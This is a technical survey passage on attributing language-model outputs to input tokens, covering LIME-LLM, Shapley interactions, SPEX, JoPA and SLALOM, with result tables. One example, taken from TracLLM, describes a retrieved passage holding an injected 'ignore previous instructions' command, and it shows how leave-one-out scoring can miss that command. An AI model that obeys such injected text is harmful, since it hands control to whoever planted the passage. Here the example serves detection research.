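2. Ask the language model for one fluent text that keeps the chosen words exactly and fills the other places.
3. In half of the samples, ask for words that preserve the classifier's answer. In the other half, ask for words that push it towards a different answer.
4. Run the classifier on the 20 resulting texts and fit a weighted linear model, as in LIME.

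The requirement to keep words exactly is a response to LLiMe, an earlier method in which a language model paraphrases the text freely. A paraphrase can change vocabulary, grammar and tone at once, so the linear model cannot separate their effects.

Mihaila and colleagues tested the method on 150 short texts that BERT classifiers had labelled correctly: 50 film reviews (SST-2), 50 hateful or offensive posts (HateXplain) and 50 ungrammatical sentences (CoLA). Human annotators marked the words that justified each label. The table shows the probability that a marked word outranks an unmarked one. Random scores would give 0.5.

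| Method | Film reviews | Hateful posts | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP, partition explainer | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM comes first in every column, and Mihaila and colleagues attribute LIME's low scores to broken text. That explanation doesn't fit the numbers well, and something else probably contributed, perhaps the sign convention or the class that LIME explained. If broken text only made the scores noisy, they would be near 0.5. A score of 0.255 means that LIME systematically ranked the marked words low, and reversing its ranking would give 0.745, higher than anything in the table. SHAP also works with broken text, and it scored 0.544 on the same sentences.

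The test also measures agreement with people rather than faithfulness to the classifier, which gives LIME-LLM an advantage over deletion. LIME-LLM tends to mask words that already look important, such as strong sentiment words, and its language model has learned which words people associate with praise or abuse. A high score could come partly from those associations, even if the classifier relied on something else.

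The score for "terrible" depends on both the classifier and how often each instruction in step 3 applies to the word. Replacing it with "awful" to preserve the answer will hardly change the output, but replacing it with "great" to reverse the answer will probably flip the output.

In Mihaila and colleagues' own checks, the results varied considerably with the second model, which writes the samples, even though the classifiers and texts stayed the same. For film reviews, the result was 0.681 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.578 with GPT-4.1. On the grammar task, the result fell to 0.544 with Gemini 3 Flash, level with SHAP.

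### Do large language models cope better?

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) still warns that deleting tokens can cause a distribution shift, and *Noiser* (2025) adds limited noise to the embeddings instead of editing tokens. Much of this problem would disappear if newer models read damaged text as easily as people read typos, but researchers have not assumed that they do.

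In November 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested eight large language models on sentence-pair benchmarks with all the nouns removed. They calculated how much of its above-chance accuracy each model kept. For example, a model that falls from 90% to 60% on a task where guessing gives 50% has kept a quarter. The table includes RoBERTa, an older model trained on the tasks, for comparison. ANLI is a benchmark whose writers tried to make models answer incorrectly, and RTE is a smaller, older benchmark.

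| Model | MNLI | RTE | ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 72% | 19% | 24% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70% | 30% | 19% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68% | 40% | 14% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63% | 40% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 48% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 37% | 25% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47% | 29% | 25% |
| Grok 4.7, with reasoning | 43% | 34% | 38% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36% | 17% | 23% |

The large models are not clearly more tolerant of missing words than RoBERTa. They all kept less of their accuracy than RoBERTa on MNLI, most kept more on RTE, and the results on ANLI are mixed. Size made little difference between the two OLMo models, which had the same training data. Grok, the only model that reasoned before answering, did best on ANLI, but Talman and Chatzikyriakidis ran it on only 400 items per task.

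Some models also favoured a single answer more heavily when the text was damaged. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave its most frequent answer to 52% of intact MNLI items and 87% of those without nouns. Muse Glimmer gave one answer to at least 96% of the items on three benchmarks. The percentages in the table are corrected for this tendency where the models' answer probabilities were available. Without the correction, DeepSeek's figure for MNLI would have been 22% instead of 49%.

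LIME and SHAP don't correct for the damage that removing tokens does to a text. Suppose missing tokens lower the log-odds of an answer by an amount that depends only on how many are missing, reaching 2 when all 20 tokens of a text are gone. Shapley values divide that effect equally, so every token gets an extra +0.1 regardless of its meaning. A long text can therefore get many small scores that come only from this damage.

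When models tolerate missing words, it is often because the remaining text reveals the answer. MNLI's second sentences contain words that hint at the label, such as "not" in contradictions. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis had 368 new items written and checked, some in MNLI's style and some without the best-known clues. When nouns were removed, all eight models kept more of their accuracy on the MNLI-style items than on the others. When only nouns and verbs remained, which removes "not", all seven models tested this way kept more of their accuracy on the items without the clues.

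Prior knowledge can have the same effect. On yes/no questions about biomedicine, five of the models kept 64–89% of their above-chance performance without any of the evidence passage, most likely because they had learned many of the answers in training.

Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, found something similar in programming. They repeatedly deleted a tenth of the remaining words from the descriptions of 50 well-known coding problems. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash still wrote programs that passed the original tests about 85% of the time. Ismailov and Asanova report removing 90% of the text in the end, although ten such cuts would remove only about 65%.

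The prompt still contained the function's name, which was often enough to identify the problem. When a neutral placeholder replaced the name, the median pass rate fell to 65%. With the name in place, deleting almost any single word of the description would probably change nothing, so leave-one-out would score nearly all of them close to zero.

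## What is missed when tokens are tested one at a time?

When two parts of a text supply the same information, each can hide the effect of deleting the other, as the function names did in those coding prompts. Leave-one-out removes only one part at a time, so the model relies on the other, and both score close to zero.

Two statements, A and B, are enough to show the problem. The table covers three hypothetical models that output 1 given both statements and 0 given neither. "Tested alone" means the output given only that statement minus the output given neither.

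| How the model uses A and B | Leave-one-out | Tested alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| It needs both | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Each adds 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Two statements can be added in only two orders, so the Shapley value is the average of the other two scores. Averaging removes the misleading zeros, but it also gives all three models the same Shapley values. These values therefore don't show that bringing the output down to 0 requires deleting both statements if either is enough, but only one if the model needs both.

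The scores also shrink as the number of statements grows. If any one of m copies is enough, a copy raises the output only when it is added first, so its Shapley value is 1/m. If the model needs all m statements, a statement raises the output only when it is added last, so its value is again 1/m. Ten statements therefore get 0.1 each in both cases, even though deleting nine of them changes nothing when any one is enough, and deleting just one drops the output to 0 when all are needed.

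### Dates, heights and doctors

*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025), which traces a language model's answer to passages in its input, gives examples of both failures. In one, a user asks when the second season of *Andor* comes out. One passage gives the date as April 22, 2025, and another is an injected command to ignore previous instructions and output that date. Removing either passage leaves the other, so leave-one-out gives both a low score. An investigator looking for the injected command could miss it, even though it can produce the answer by itself.

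In the other example, the question is whether Alice or Charlie is taller. One passage says "Alice is taller than Bob" and another says "Bob is taller than Charlie". Neither passage supports the answer alone, so testing each one by itself fails, while leave-one-out works well.

Scores from real models are less clear-cut than those in the table because a model can give an answer some probability without seeing either passage. Suppose a model gives the answer "Alice" a probability of 0.40 with neither passage, 0.50 with only one and 0.95 with both. Each passage then scores 0.10 when tested alone, 0.45 with leave-one-out and 0.275 as a Shapley value.

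Wang and colleagues object that the Shapley average dilutes a passage's score by including orders in which the passage is added before its partner, so TracLLM averages only the largest contributions. In the table, keeping only the larger of the two contributions would change every Shapley value in the first two rows to 1, and the two rows would still be identical.

Different words can carry some of the same information. Chang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *JOPA*, use the prompt "Write a story about the doctor and his patient". If "doctor" is missing, the model can infer it from "patient", and vice versa. Both words therefore get low leave-one-out scores, and Chang and colleagues expect the method to rank "his" highest.

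### Measuring an interaction

Telling these cases apart requires a score for the pair. The interaction between A and B is the part of their joint effect that is not the sum of their separate effects:

I(A, B) = v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither)

It is −1 when either statement is enough, +1 when the model needs both, and 0 when each adds 0.5.

For "not bad", the interaction is 1 − (−0.5) − (−2) + 0 = 3.5. The phrase's log-odds of +1 are then the sum of −0.5 for "not", −2 for "bad" and +3.5 for the combination.

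The earlier scores for this phrase differ only in how much of the 3.5 interaction is added to each word. Leave-one-out adds all of it to each word, so it counts the interaction twice and gives "not" +3 and "bad" +1.5. The Shapley value adds half to each word, so "not" gets −0.5 + 1.75 = +1.25 and "bad" gets −2 + 1.75 = −0.25.

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example from a film review, "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that assign one score per word give both "never" and "fails" positive scores, although the positive meaning comes from their combination.

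An interaction also depends on the scale of the output. If two words of praise each add 2 to the log-odds, starting from 0, they don't interact on that scale. But in probabilities, the output rises from 0.50 to 0.88 with one word and to 0.98 with both, so the interaction is 0.98 − 0.88 − 0.88 + 0.50 = −0.28. The words look partly redundant only because a probability cannot exceed 1.

The sign of an interaction is also easy to misread. *How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) discusses a review in which "bad" and "awful" have a positive interaction. Suppose, for illustration, that "bad" alone gives log-odds of −2, "awful" alone gives −2.5, and the two together give −3. The interaction is −3 + 2 + 2.5 = +1.5, because the second word lowers the log-odds by less than it would alone. A reader who sees the positive score will probably think the two words together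 express praise.

Tsang and colleagues therefore use interactions only to find groups of words. Their method, Archipelago, tests each pair twice, once with all the other words present and once with all of them absent, and merges overlapping pairs into larger groups. It then scores a group by its effect when everything else is absent, so "bad" and "awful" together get −3. This score is much easier to understand, but it doesn't distinguish "either" from "both", because the group of A and B scores 1 in each case.

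### From pairs to larger groups

In a longer text, the interaction between two words can change with the words around them. The Shapley interaction index averages it over all the coalitions S that contain neither word:

I(i, j) = Σ over S of ( |S|! (M − |S| − 2)! / (M − 1)! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S) )

In "not bad film", the interaction between "not" and "bad" is 3.5 with or without "film", so the index is 3.5. The index is 0 for the other two pairs.

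Listing this index next to unadjusted Shapley values breaks completeness, since 1.25 − 0.25 + 3.5 is 4.5 instead of 1. The shapiq tutorial uses a variant called k-SII, which subtracts half of each pair's interaction from both words' Shapley values. This again gives −0.5, −2 and +3.5, which sum to 1.

In the tutorial's example review, "I really loved this amazing film", the estimated Shapley values are 0.156 for "amazing", 0.147 for "loved" and 0.137 for "really". These values cannot show whether the classifier treats "really" as praise in its own right or as something that strengthens "loved", which is why someone might want the extra numbers.

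Testing pairs may not be enough either. If a model outputs 1 only when it has all three passages in a set, and 0 otherwise, there is a single three-way interaction of 1. An index limited to pairs has to divide that 1 among pairs and single passages. The Shapley-Taylor index gives 1/3 to each of the three pairs. Faith-Shap, another such index, gives 1/2 to each pair and −1/6 to each passage. Both sets of scores add up to 1, but it would be hard to guess from either that the model needs all three passages. Shapley values have the same problem with interactions between pairs.

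Raising the limit quickly becomes expensive:

| Tokens | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 166,167,000 |

Archipelago does two tests on each pair of tokens. The tests share many of their runs, but testing every pair still takes 10,102 runs for 100 tokens and about a million for 1,000. In their experiments, Kang and colleagues could compute pairwise indices for inputs of up to 63 words or sentences but not for longer ones.

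### SPEX

Kang and colleagues' method, SPEX, avoids checking every combination of tokens by assuming that only a few matter. It rewrites the value function v as a Fourier transform, a sum with one coefficient for every possible set of tokens. Each coefficient is added when an even number of its set's tokens are present and subtracted when the number is odd.

For "not bad film", the coefficients are −0.375 for the empty set, −0.625 for "not", 0.125 for "bad" and 0.875 for the pair "not" and "bad". The four sets that include "film" have coefficients of zero. Multiplying the pair's coefficient by 4 gives the interaction of 3.5. In this example, multiplying the single-word coefficients by −2 gives the Shapley values.

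SPEX looks for the large coefficients as follows:

1. Choose which tokens to mask using an error-correcting code, the kind of code that lets a receiver repair a message sent over a noisy line. Run the model on each masked text.
2. Combine the outputs so that the coefficients fall into a limited number of bins. If few coefficients are large, many bins will contain only one large coefficient.
3. Work out which tokens that coefficient belongs to. Changing the masks in a planned way flips its sign in a pattern that depends on its tokens, and the decoder can read this pattern despite the noise from small coefficients.
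4. Subtract the coefficients found so far and repeat, since this may leave another large one alone in its bin.

The resulting surrogate model has terms for groups of words as well as single words. Kang and colleagues measured its faithfulness by how well it predicted the real model's output on 10,000 randomly masked copies of each input. They used R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a surrogate that always predicts the average output, and negative for anything worse.

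The tests covered film reviews and questions from DROP and HotpotQA. DROP requires counting or arithmetic over a paragraph, while HotpotQA requires combining facts from several articles. The "pairs" column shows Faith-Banzhaf, an index fitted to single inputs and pairs.

| Input | SPEX | Pairs | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.67 | −0.25 |
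| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | too slow | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.29 | −0.07 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | too slow | 0.46 | −0.23 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.38 | −1.09 |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | too slow | 0.53 | −0.31 |

SPEX has its largest advantage over LIME on short HotpotQA inputs, where answering the questions requires combining several sentences. On longer inputs the gap is around 0.1. Using only pairs captures much of the improvement for reviews and does slightly better than SPEX on HotpotQA inputs of 32–63 sentences.

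SHAP's R² values look worse than they should. Completeness requires Shapley values to sum to the difference between the model's outputs on the full and the empty text, but random masking removes about half the words. In the model that needs both statements, the sum of Shapley values predicts 0.5 when one statement is present, and its R² is 0.33. Lowering every prediction by 0.25 raises R² to 0.67 without changing either statement's score. So a poor R² doesn't necessarily mean SHAP ranks the words badly, although values as low as −17 probably also reflect errors in estimating the scores.

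R² has another weakness for long texts. Nearly every random copy of a 1,000-word review keeps between 450 and 550 words, so R² describes how well a surrogate predicts the model's response to reviews missing about half their words. A surrogate could do well on those and still be wrong about the effect of deleting one or two words.

SPEX also needs many model runs. In these tests it used 16,128 runs for inputs of 8–11 parts, 31,488 for 93–215 parts and 43,008 for 974–1,992 parts. For a text of 14 words or fewer, running the model on every coalition would take fewer runs. A smaller setting uses a sixteenth as many runs but lowers faithfulness.

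Kang and colleagues also tried SPEX on a modified trolley problem, where the trolley is heading away from five people and pulling the lever might strain your muscles. The models had to judge whether the statement "You should not pull the lever" is true. GPT-4o mini wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the most negative scores to the two uses of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both uses of "trolley", which fits the suspicion that the model was answering the famous version of the puzzle.

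A smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, answered correctly 11.8% of the time. Its most negative SHAP values were for words such as "pulling" and "lever". SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the sentence about muscle strain, and to an interaction among "you", "haven't" and "yet". Deleting that sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%, even though the risk of strain is a reason not to pull the lever. The deletion is better evidence than a plausible-looking list of scores because it tests a prediction, but it covers only one puzzle, and many of the negative scores were for individual words.

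### ProxySPEX

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of runs by using a pattern in the interactions that SPEX had found. When a group of tokens had a large coefficient, the smaller groups inside it usually did too. In 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images, removing one token from a group with a large coefficient left a group that also had one more than 80% of the time.

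If a model needs three passages together, the arithmetic of the Fourier transform produces eight coefficients of equal size, one for each subset of the three. This pattern is useful for finding interactions, but it doesn't show that the model uses each passage and each pair separately.

ProxySPEX runs the model on randomly masked texts and trains gradient-boosted trees to predict the outputs. Each of these small decision trees corrects the errors of the ones before it. A tree that splits on "never" and then on "fails" represents their interaction, so there is no need to list all the pairs. The program then converts the trees into Fourier coefficients and keeps the largest. About 200 are enough for the film reviews.

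Butler and colleagues report that ProxySPEX matches the faithfulness of SPEX with about a tenth of the runs. They also compared ProxySPEX with the lasso, fitted without interaction terms, using between 2n log₂ n and 8n log₂ n runs for an input of n parts. For a 256-word review, that is between 4,096 and 16,384 runs. ProxySPEX was about 15–25% more faithful than the lasso on average over four datasets. As the number of runs grew, the lasso stopped improving while ProxySPEX kept improving. This would be expected if the lasso's remaining errors come from missing interaction terms rather than too little data.

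The method takes little computation because it relies on large interactions occurring together with the smaller ones inside them. In a simulation with ten five-way interactions and none of those smaller ones, the trees performed poorly.

### JoPA

Chang and colleagues' method, JoPA, searches for a small set of k prompt tokens whose removal together most reduces the probability of the model's original response. It doesn't try to describe all the interactions. For "doctor" and "patient", it tests the effect of removing both together.

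A 50-token prompt contains 19,600 sets of three tokens, so JoPA searches instead of trying them all. It calculates gradients once to estimate each token's influence and starts by masking the k tokens with the highest estimates. It then repeatedly swaps a masked token for an unmasked one, using the gradients to guide a random choice of candidates, and keeps each swap that makes the original response less likely. With enough attempts, it reaches a set that no single swap can improve, though a very different set might still be better.

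Chang and colleagues tested JoPA on about 110 prompts from each of three datasets. The table shows how much of the original response's probability remained after masking three tokens, adjusted for the response's length, so lower is better. "One at a time" refers to leave-one-out in the Captum software library.

| Model and prompts | Random tokens | One at a time | JoPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, instructions | 0.842 | 0.602 | 0.549 |
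| LLaMA-2, news | 0.944 | 0.910 | 0.604 |
| LLaMA-2, counselling | 0.958 | 0.760 | 0.701 |
| Vicuna, instructions | 0.891 | 0.654 | 0.589 |
| Vicuna, news | 0.891 | 0.376 | 0.317 |
| Vicuna, counselling | 0.972 | 0.811 | 0.783 |

Joint search made a large difference for LLaMA-2 on news, where tokens chosen one at a time were barely better than random tokens. In the table's other five rows, it improved the result by only 0.03 to 0.07. The comparison also favours JoPA, because the table measures almost exactly what JoPA searches for.

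A more independent test has the model respond to the masked prompt, then compares the new response's meaning with that of the original response. For LLaMA-2, masking the tokens JoPA chose lowered the similarity score by 0.04 to 0.06 more than masking those leave-one-out chose. For Vicuna, the difference was at most 0.01. Chang and colleagues suggest that Vicuna is worse at inferring missing words from context, which would reduce the benefit of a joint search.

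They also report that JoPA took about 15 seconds per prompt, while Captum took between 1,170 and 1,807 seconds. They attribute Captum's time to processing the response token by token. Leave-one-out itself doesn't have to be that slow, because each run can score a fixed response in one pass.

JoPA needs gradients, so it cannot explain a model that users can only query. The user also has to choose k, the number of tokens to mask. If a prompt contains four copies of a date, masking three of them may not change the output. If the model needs both of two statements, masking either one is enough to change the output, so a search for two tokens could return one of the statements and an irrelevant word. JoPA handles redundancy well, but it doesn't show how the tokens it returns work together.

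### Reading a list of interactions

The SPEX and ProxySPEX papers acknowledge that interactions are harder to read than single scores. Word scores can be shown as colours over the text, whereas a group of four scattered words with a negative coefficient takes some thought to interpret. A set of 200 coefficients does not necessarily contain more numbers, since a 300-word review already produces up to 300 word scores.

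Converting the Fourier coefficients to another form can make them easier to read. The eight coefficients for three jointly necessary passages become a single term that applies when all three are present. The same conversion turns three interchangeable copies into seven terms with alternating signs. Butler and colleagues also provide a conversion to terms that apply when any member of a group is present, which reduces the three copies to one term but splits the jointly necessary passages into several. Which form is easier to read depends on whether the model needs all of the passages or any one of them, and this is often what the reader is trying to find out.

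There is also little evidence yet about how widely these methods work. The SPEX experiments used three datasets, and the ProxySPEX comparison used four. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, 2026) calls for testing interpretation methods on at least dozens of varied tasks, and it includes SPEX among the methods that fall short of some of its standards. Yu also co-authored the SPEX and ProxySPEX papers.

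For a handful of passages, removing each one and then each pair is a much simpler check that covers many cases. With ten passages, it takes 56 runs, including one on the full input. If the *Andor* date and the injected command are among them, both will score near zero when removed separately, but removing them together will change the output. If a third passage had the same date, removing the pair would again leave the output nearly unchanged.

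## Can one number per token describe a transformer?

In a transformer, a token's effect can depend on every other token in the text, because all the tokens share a fixed amount of attention. To update a position, the model scores each token's relevance to it. The softmax function exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, which produces positive weights that sum to one. The position then receives the weighted average of the tokens' value vectors, which hold the information that each token passes on.

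If three tokens have raw scores of 2, −1 and 1, their weights are 70.5%, 3.5% and 26%. Removing the third token raises the first token's weight to 95%, even though its raw score is still 2.

Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) prove in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* that the averaging in attention conflicts with the additive models behind most attribution scores. An additive model gives each token a weight, which may depend on its position, and outputs the sum of the weights plus a constant. LIME fits such a model explicitly. SHAP doesn't, but people read its scores as if it did when they take a score of +0.3 to mean that removing the token would lower the output by 0.3.

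### Repeating a word

The proof uses texts that repeat a single word, such as "perfect", "perfect perfect" and so on. It leaves out position embeddings, the vectors that tell a model where each token stands. For a text with k copies of the word:

1. All the copies start as the same vector, so they have the same value vector v and the same raw attention score.
2. Softmax gives each copy a weight of 1/k.
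3. The weighted average is k × (1/k) × v = v, whatever k is.
4. The rest of the layer processes each position separately, so every position ends up with the same vector again. The same reasoning then applies to the next layer.
5. The classifier reads one of these vectors, so it gives the same output for one copy as for ten.

An additive model's output changes with each added copy of the word unless the word's weight is zero beyond the first position. A transformer of this kind therefore cannot match an additive model on all texts, except in trivial cases such as a constant output. Using several attention heads in parallel doesn't help, because each head's average is the same for any number of copies, k. The result also holds when tokens can attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, as in GPT models. The third copy, for example, then averages three identical vectors instead of k, which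 gives the same vector.

### Ten words with known weights

Leemann and colleagues then tested whether ordinary transformers, with position embeddings, could learn to add word weights. They built random texts, averaging 15 words each, from a vocabulary of ten words. "Perfect" had a weight of 1.5, "best" 1.0 and "good" 0.6, while "worst", "bad" and "ok" had the corresponding negative weights. "The", "we", "movie" and "watch" had weights of zero. They drew each text's label at random, using the sum of its weights as the log-odds of a positive label.

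A simple network without attention learned the pattern well. When Leemann and colleagues repeated "perfect", its output rose roughly as it should, but the outputs of BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 stayed almost constant. Adding layers made no difference. A four-layer BERT gave these log-odds:

| Text | Correct | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| perfect | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| perfect perfect | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| worst | −1.5 | −2.6 |
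| worst worst | −3.0 | −2.5 |
| worst perfect | 0 | 0.0 |

SHAP scores have the same problem. Every "perfect" should get 1.5, but for BERT and GPT-2 the scores were too high in short texts and too low in long ones. If the output stays at 2.5 however many copies the text contains, and the empty text has log-odds of 0, SHAP gives a single copy 2.5 and each of five copies 0.5. It splits the 2.5 equally because any one copy is enough to produce it, as with interchangeable passages.

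The test is harsher than it looks, though. Given how Leemann and colleagues drew text lengths, only about one training text in two million would have had two words or fewer, and the models trained on at most 25,000 texts. The labels also contain almost no information about large sums. Five copies of "perfect" make a positive label 99.94% likely and ten make it 99.99997% likely, so a model could hardly learn the difference from binary labels.

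It is fairer to test the linear model on new texts of the same kind as the training data. Leemann and colleagues fitted a linear model to the transformers' outputs on such texts and found a mean squared error between 0.20 and 0.51, depending on the transformer. The correct log-odds have a variance of about 5.6. If the transformers' outputs vary about as much, the linear model accounts for more than 90% of the variation, even though it fails on repeated "perfect".

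Leemann and colleagues also tried an additive model with a separate weight for each word at each position, and its error was higher than the linear model's in all 12 settings. This result is weak evidence about additive models in general. The position-specific model includes the linear one as a special case, so its extra error probably comes from the penalty they used to stabilise the fit.

### A value and an importance

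Their alternative is SLALOM, the Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model. It gives each token two numbers: a value v, which is the output when the token stands alone, and an importance s, which determines its weight alongside other tokens. The output is the weighted average of the values:

F = Σ αᵢvᵢ, where αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

For example, a text could contain the three words "great" (v = 2, s = 2), "the" (v = 0.5, s = −1) and "dull" (v = −2, s = 1). The importances s are the raw scores from the start of this section, so the weights are again 70.5%, 3.5% and 26%. The output is 0.705 × 2 + 0.035 × 0.5 − 0.26 × 2, or about 0.91.

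Removing "the" raises the output to about 0.92, because its value of 0.5, though positive, is below the text's average and pulls that average down. But when "dull" is the only other token, adding "the" raises the output from −2 to −1.70.

Several single scores are possible for each word in this text:

| Score | "great" | "the" | "dull" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term in the average, αv | +1.41 | +0.02 | −0.52 |
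| Slope, α(v − F) | +0.77 | −0.01 | −0.75 |
| Leave-one-out | +2.61 | −0.01 | −1.02 |
| Shapley value, if the empty text scores 0 | +2.26 | +0.20 | −1.55 |

The Shapley value for "the" is positive mainly because "the" raises the output from 0 to 0.5 in the orders where it comes first. SLALOM has no output for an empty text, since there is nothing to average, so whoever computes the Shapley value has to choose one, here 0.

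The slope measures how fast the output changes as a token's weight decreases slightly. Leemann and colleagues derive a "linearised" score from it. By the quotient rule, the slope is exp(s) × (v − F), divided by a total that is the same for every token. They reach this result in their appendix but then mistakenly drop F, which leaves exp(s) × v. F is the same for every token, but it is multiplied by exp(s), which varies between tokens, so dropping it can change the ranking and even the sign, as it does for "the".

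Dividing the published score by the common total gives the token's term in the average, so the divided scores add up to the output. However, the score doesn't show which way the output would move if the token were removed. The two versions nearly agree when F is close to zero and differ most in strongly positive or negative texts.

Attention weights alone would be a poor substitute for these scores. They are always positive, so the 26% for "dull" doesn't show that the word lowers the output. Sarpong and Commey also cite evidence that different attention patterns can lead to nearly the same prediction.

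### Fitting SLALOM, and what it cannot fit

In principle, n distinct tokens require only 2n − 1 model runs: n runs of single tokens to find their values, and n − 1 runs of pairs to find the differences in importance. For example, "the great" has an output of 1.93, which is 95% of the way from the value of "the" (0.5) to the value of "great" (2), so "great" has 95% of the weight. Its importance must therefore exceed that of "the" by ln(0.95/0.05), or about 3.

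This calculation is sensitive to small errors, so Leemann and colleagues fit the numbers to many samples instead. Their fast version, SLALOM-eff, runs the classifier on random pairs of tokens from the text. The more accurate version, SLALOM-fidel, deletes up to five tokens from the full text at a time. It then alternates between fitting the values and fitting the importances, holding the other set fixed each time.

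Transformers can almost perfectly learn data that follow the SLALOM formula. On a second synthetic dataset, the mean squared error in log-odds was below 0.0002. However, the comparison with the additive dataset is uneven, because the models trained on 400,000 texts for the SLALOM dataset and at most 25,000 for the additive one.

A second number per token still doesn't capture everything. SLALOM outputs a weighted average of token values, so it must score "not bad" between −2 and −0.5, the log-odds of the two words alone. It therefore cannot describe the invented classifier for "not bad film", which gave "not bad" +1. SLALOM also ignores word order, so "good, not bad" and "bad, not good" get the same output. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't cover the meaning of phrases or sentences.

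### Results on real reviews

SLALOM's best result is in predicting the effect of deletions. Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten random tokens from reviews and used each method's scores to predict the change in the classifier's output. SLALOM-fidel's squared error was up to 70% lower than that of the next-best method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output backwards through the network to the tokens.

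Part of this advantage may come from the samples. SLALOM-fidel learns from texts with a few tokens missing, which closely resemble the test texts, whereas LIME's usual samples are missing about half their words. A linear model fitted to the same samples as SLALOM-fidel would show how much the softmax formula adds, but the comparison doesn't include one.

SLALOM has no such lead when only the ranking of tokens matters. Leemann and colleagues tested the rankings by deleting the highest-scoring tokens first, which should quickly lower the predicted class's score, and by inserting them first, which should quickly raise it. The table shows averages over BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 classifiers for film reviews (IMDB) and restaurant reviews (Yelp). Higher values are better for deletion, and lower values are better for insertion. The SLALOM rows use the linearised scores.

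| Method | IMDB deletion | IMDB insertion | Yelp deletion | Yelp insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.868 | 0.032 | 0.854 | 0.018 |
| SLALOM-fidel | 0.866 | 0.032 | 0.687 | 0.021 |
| SLALOM-eff | 0.852 | 0.049 | 0.801 | 0.029 |
| LRP | 0.850 | 0.041 | 0.788 | 0.022 |
| LIME | 0.731 | 0.094 | 0.663 | 0.053 |

SHAP comes first or ties for first in every column, although it gives each token only one number. SLALOM-fidel, which predicted the effects of small deletions well, does much worse than SHAP on Yelp deletion. (The IMDB insertion test is captioned as a deletion test in the paper, but the text and appendix show that it is the insertion test.)

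LIME's poor averages are largely due to GPT-2. On IMDB insertion, where lower scores are better, LIME scored 0.230 for GPT-2, 0.024 for BERT and 0.027 for DistilBERT. SHAP did slightly worse than LIME on BERT (0.026) and DistilBERT (0.029). The GPT-2 film-review classifier was also the least accurate of the three, at 74% compared with 90% for BERT and 88% for DistilBERT.

SLALOM-eff also beat LIME and SHAP on a network without attention that classified film reviews from word frequencies. Its deletion score was 0.960, compared with 0.948 for LIME and 0.802 for SHAP. A good ranking is therefore weak evidence that SLALOM's formula matches how a transformer works.

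The two numbers seem to measure different things. In the film reviews, values had an average rank correlation of 0.64 with scores based on how often each word occurs in positive and negative reviews, compared with 0.34 for importances. Importances were slightly better at predicting which words human annotators had marked in restaurant reviews (0.724 against 0.716, where random scores would give 0.5). Values did better for BLOOM, a model with 7.1 billion parameters.

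SLALOM-eff was also faster than LIME and SHAP. With 5,000 samples, it took about 2 seconds per explanation, while LIME took 4 and SHAP took 12. LRP took 0.02 seconds, but it needs access to the network's internals.

In a case study, Leemann and colleagues used SLALOM to find words with high importance and strongly negative values in a BERT film-review classifier. These included "somehow", "probably", "however" and "surprised". They then made four small edits to a positive review, such as adding some of these words. The edits barely changed its content, but the model now classified it as negative. These edits test the scores on the model itself, as did deleting the trolley sentence that SPEX picked out.

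### How far does the theorem reach?

The proof requires every token in the input to be identical. Real inputs rarely meet this condition, even when the user repeats a single word, because BERT puts a special classification token in front of the text and many other models add a start token. Leemann and colleagues treat the classification token as an ordinary token in the proof. But when a start token precedes k copies of "perfect", the tokens are no longer all identical, and the difference lets the model count the copies.

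If all the tokens have equal raw scores, the start token gets 1/2 of the attention with one copy of "perfect", 1/3 with two and 1/11 with ten. Later parts of the network can compute the number of copies from that share. *Counting in Small Transformers* (Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová, 2024) proves that one layer can use a start token to count how often each token occurs, without position embeddings and with a single hidden neuron after the attention step. One of the paper's trained models, with two hidden neurons, counted correctly 99.9% of the time in sequences of ten tokens. Without the start token, models that small failed for the reason Leemann and colleagues give, which is that the attention weights always sum to one.

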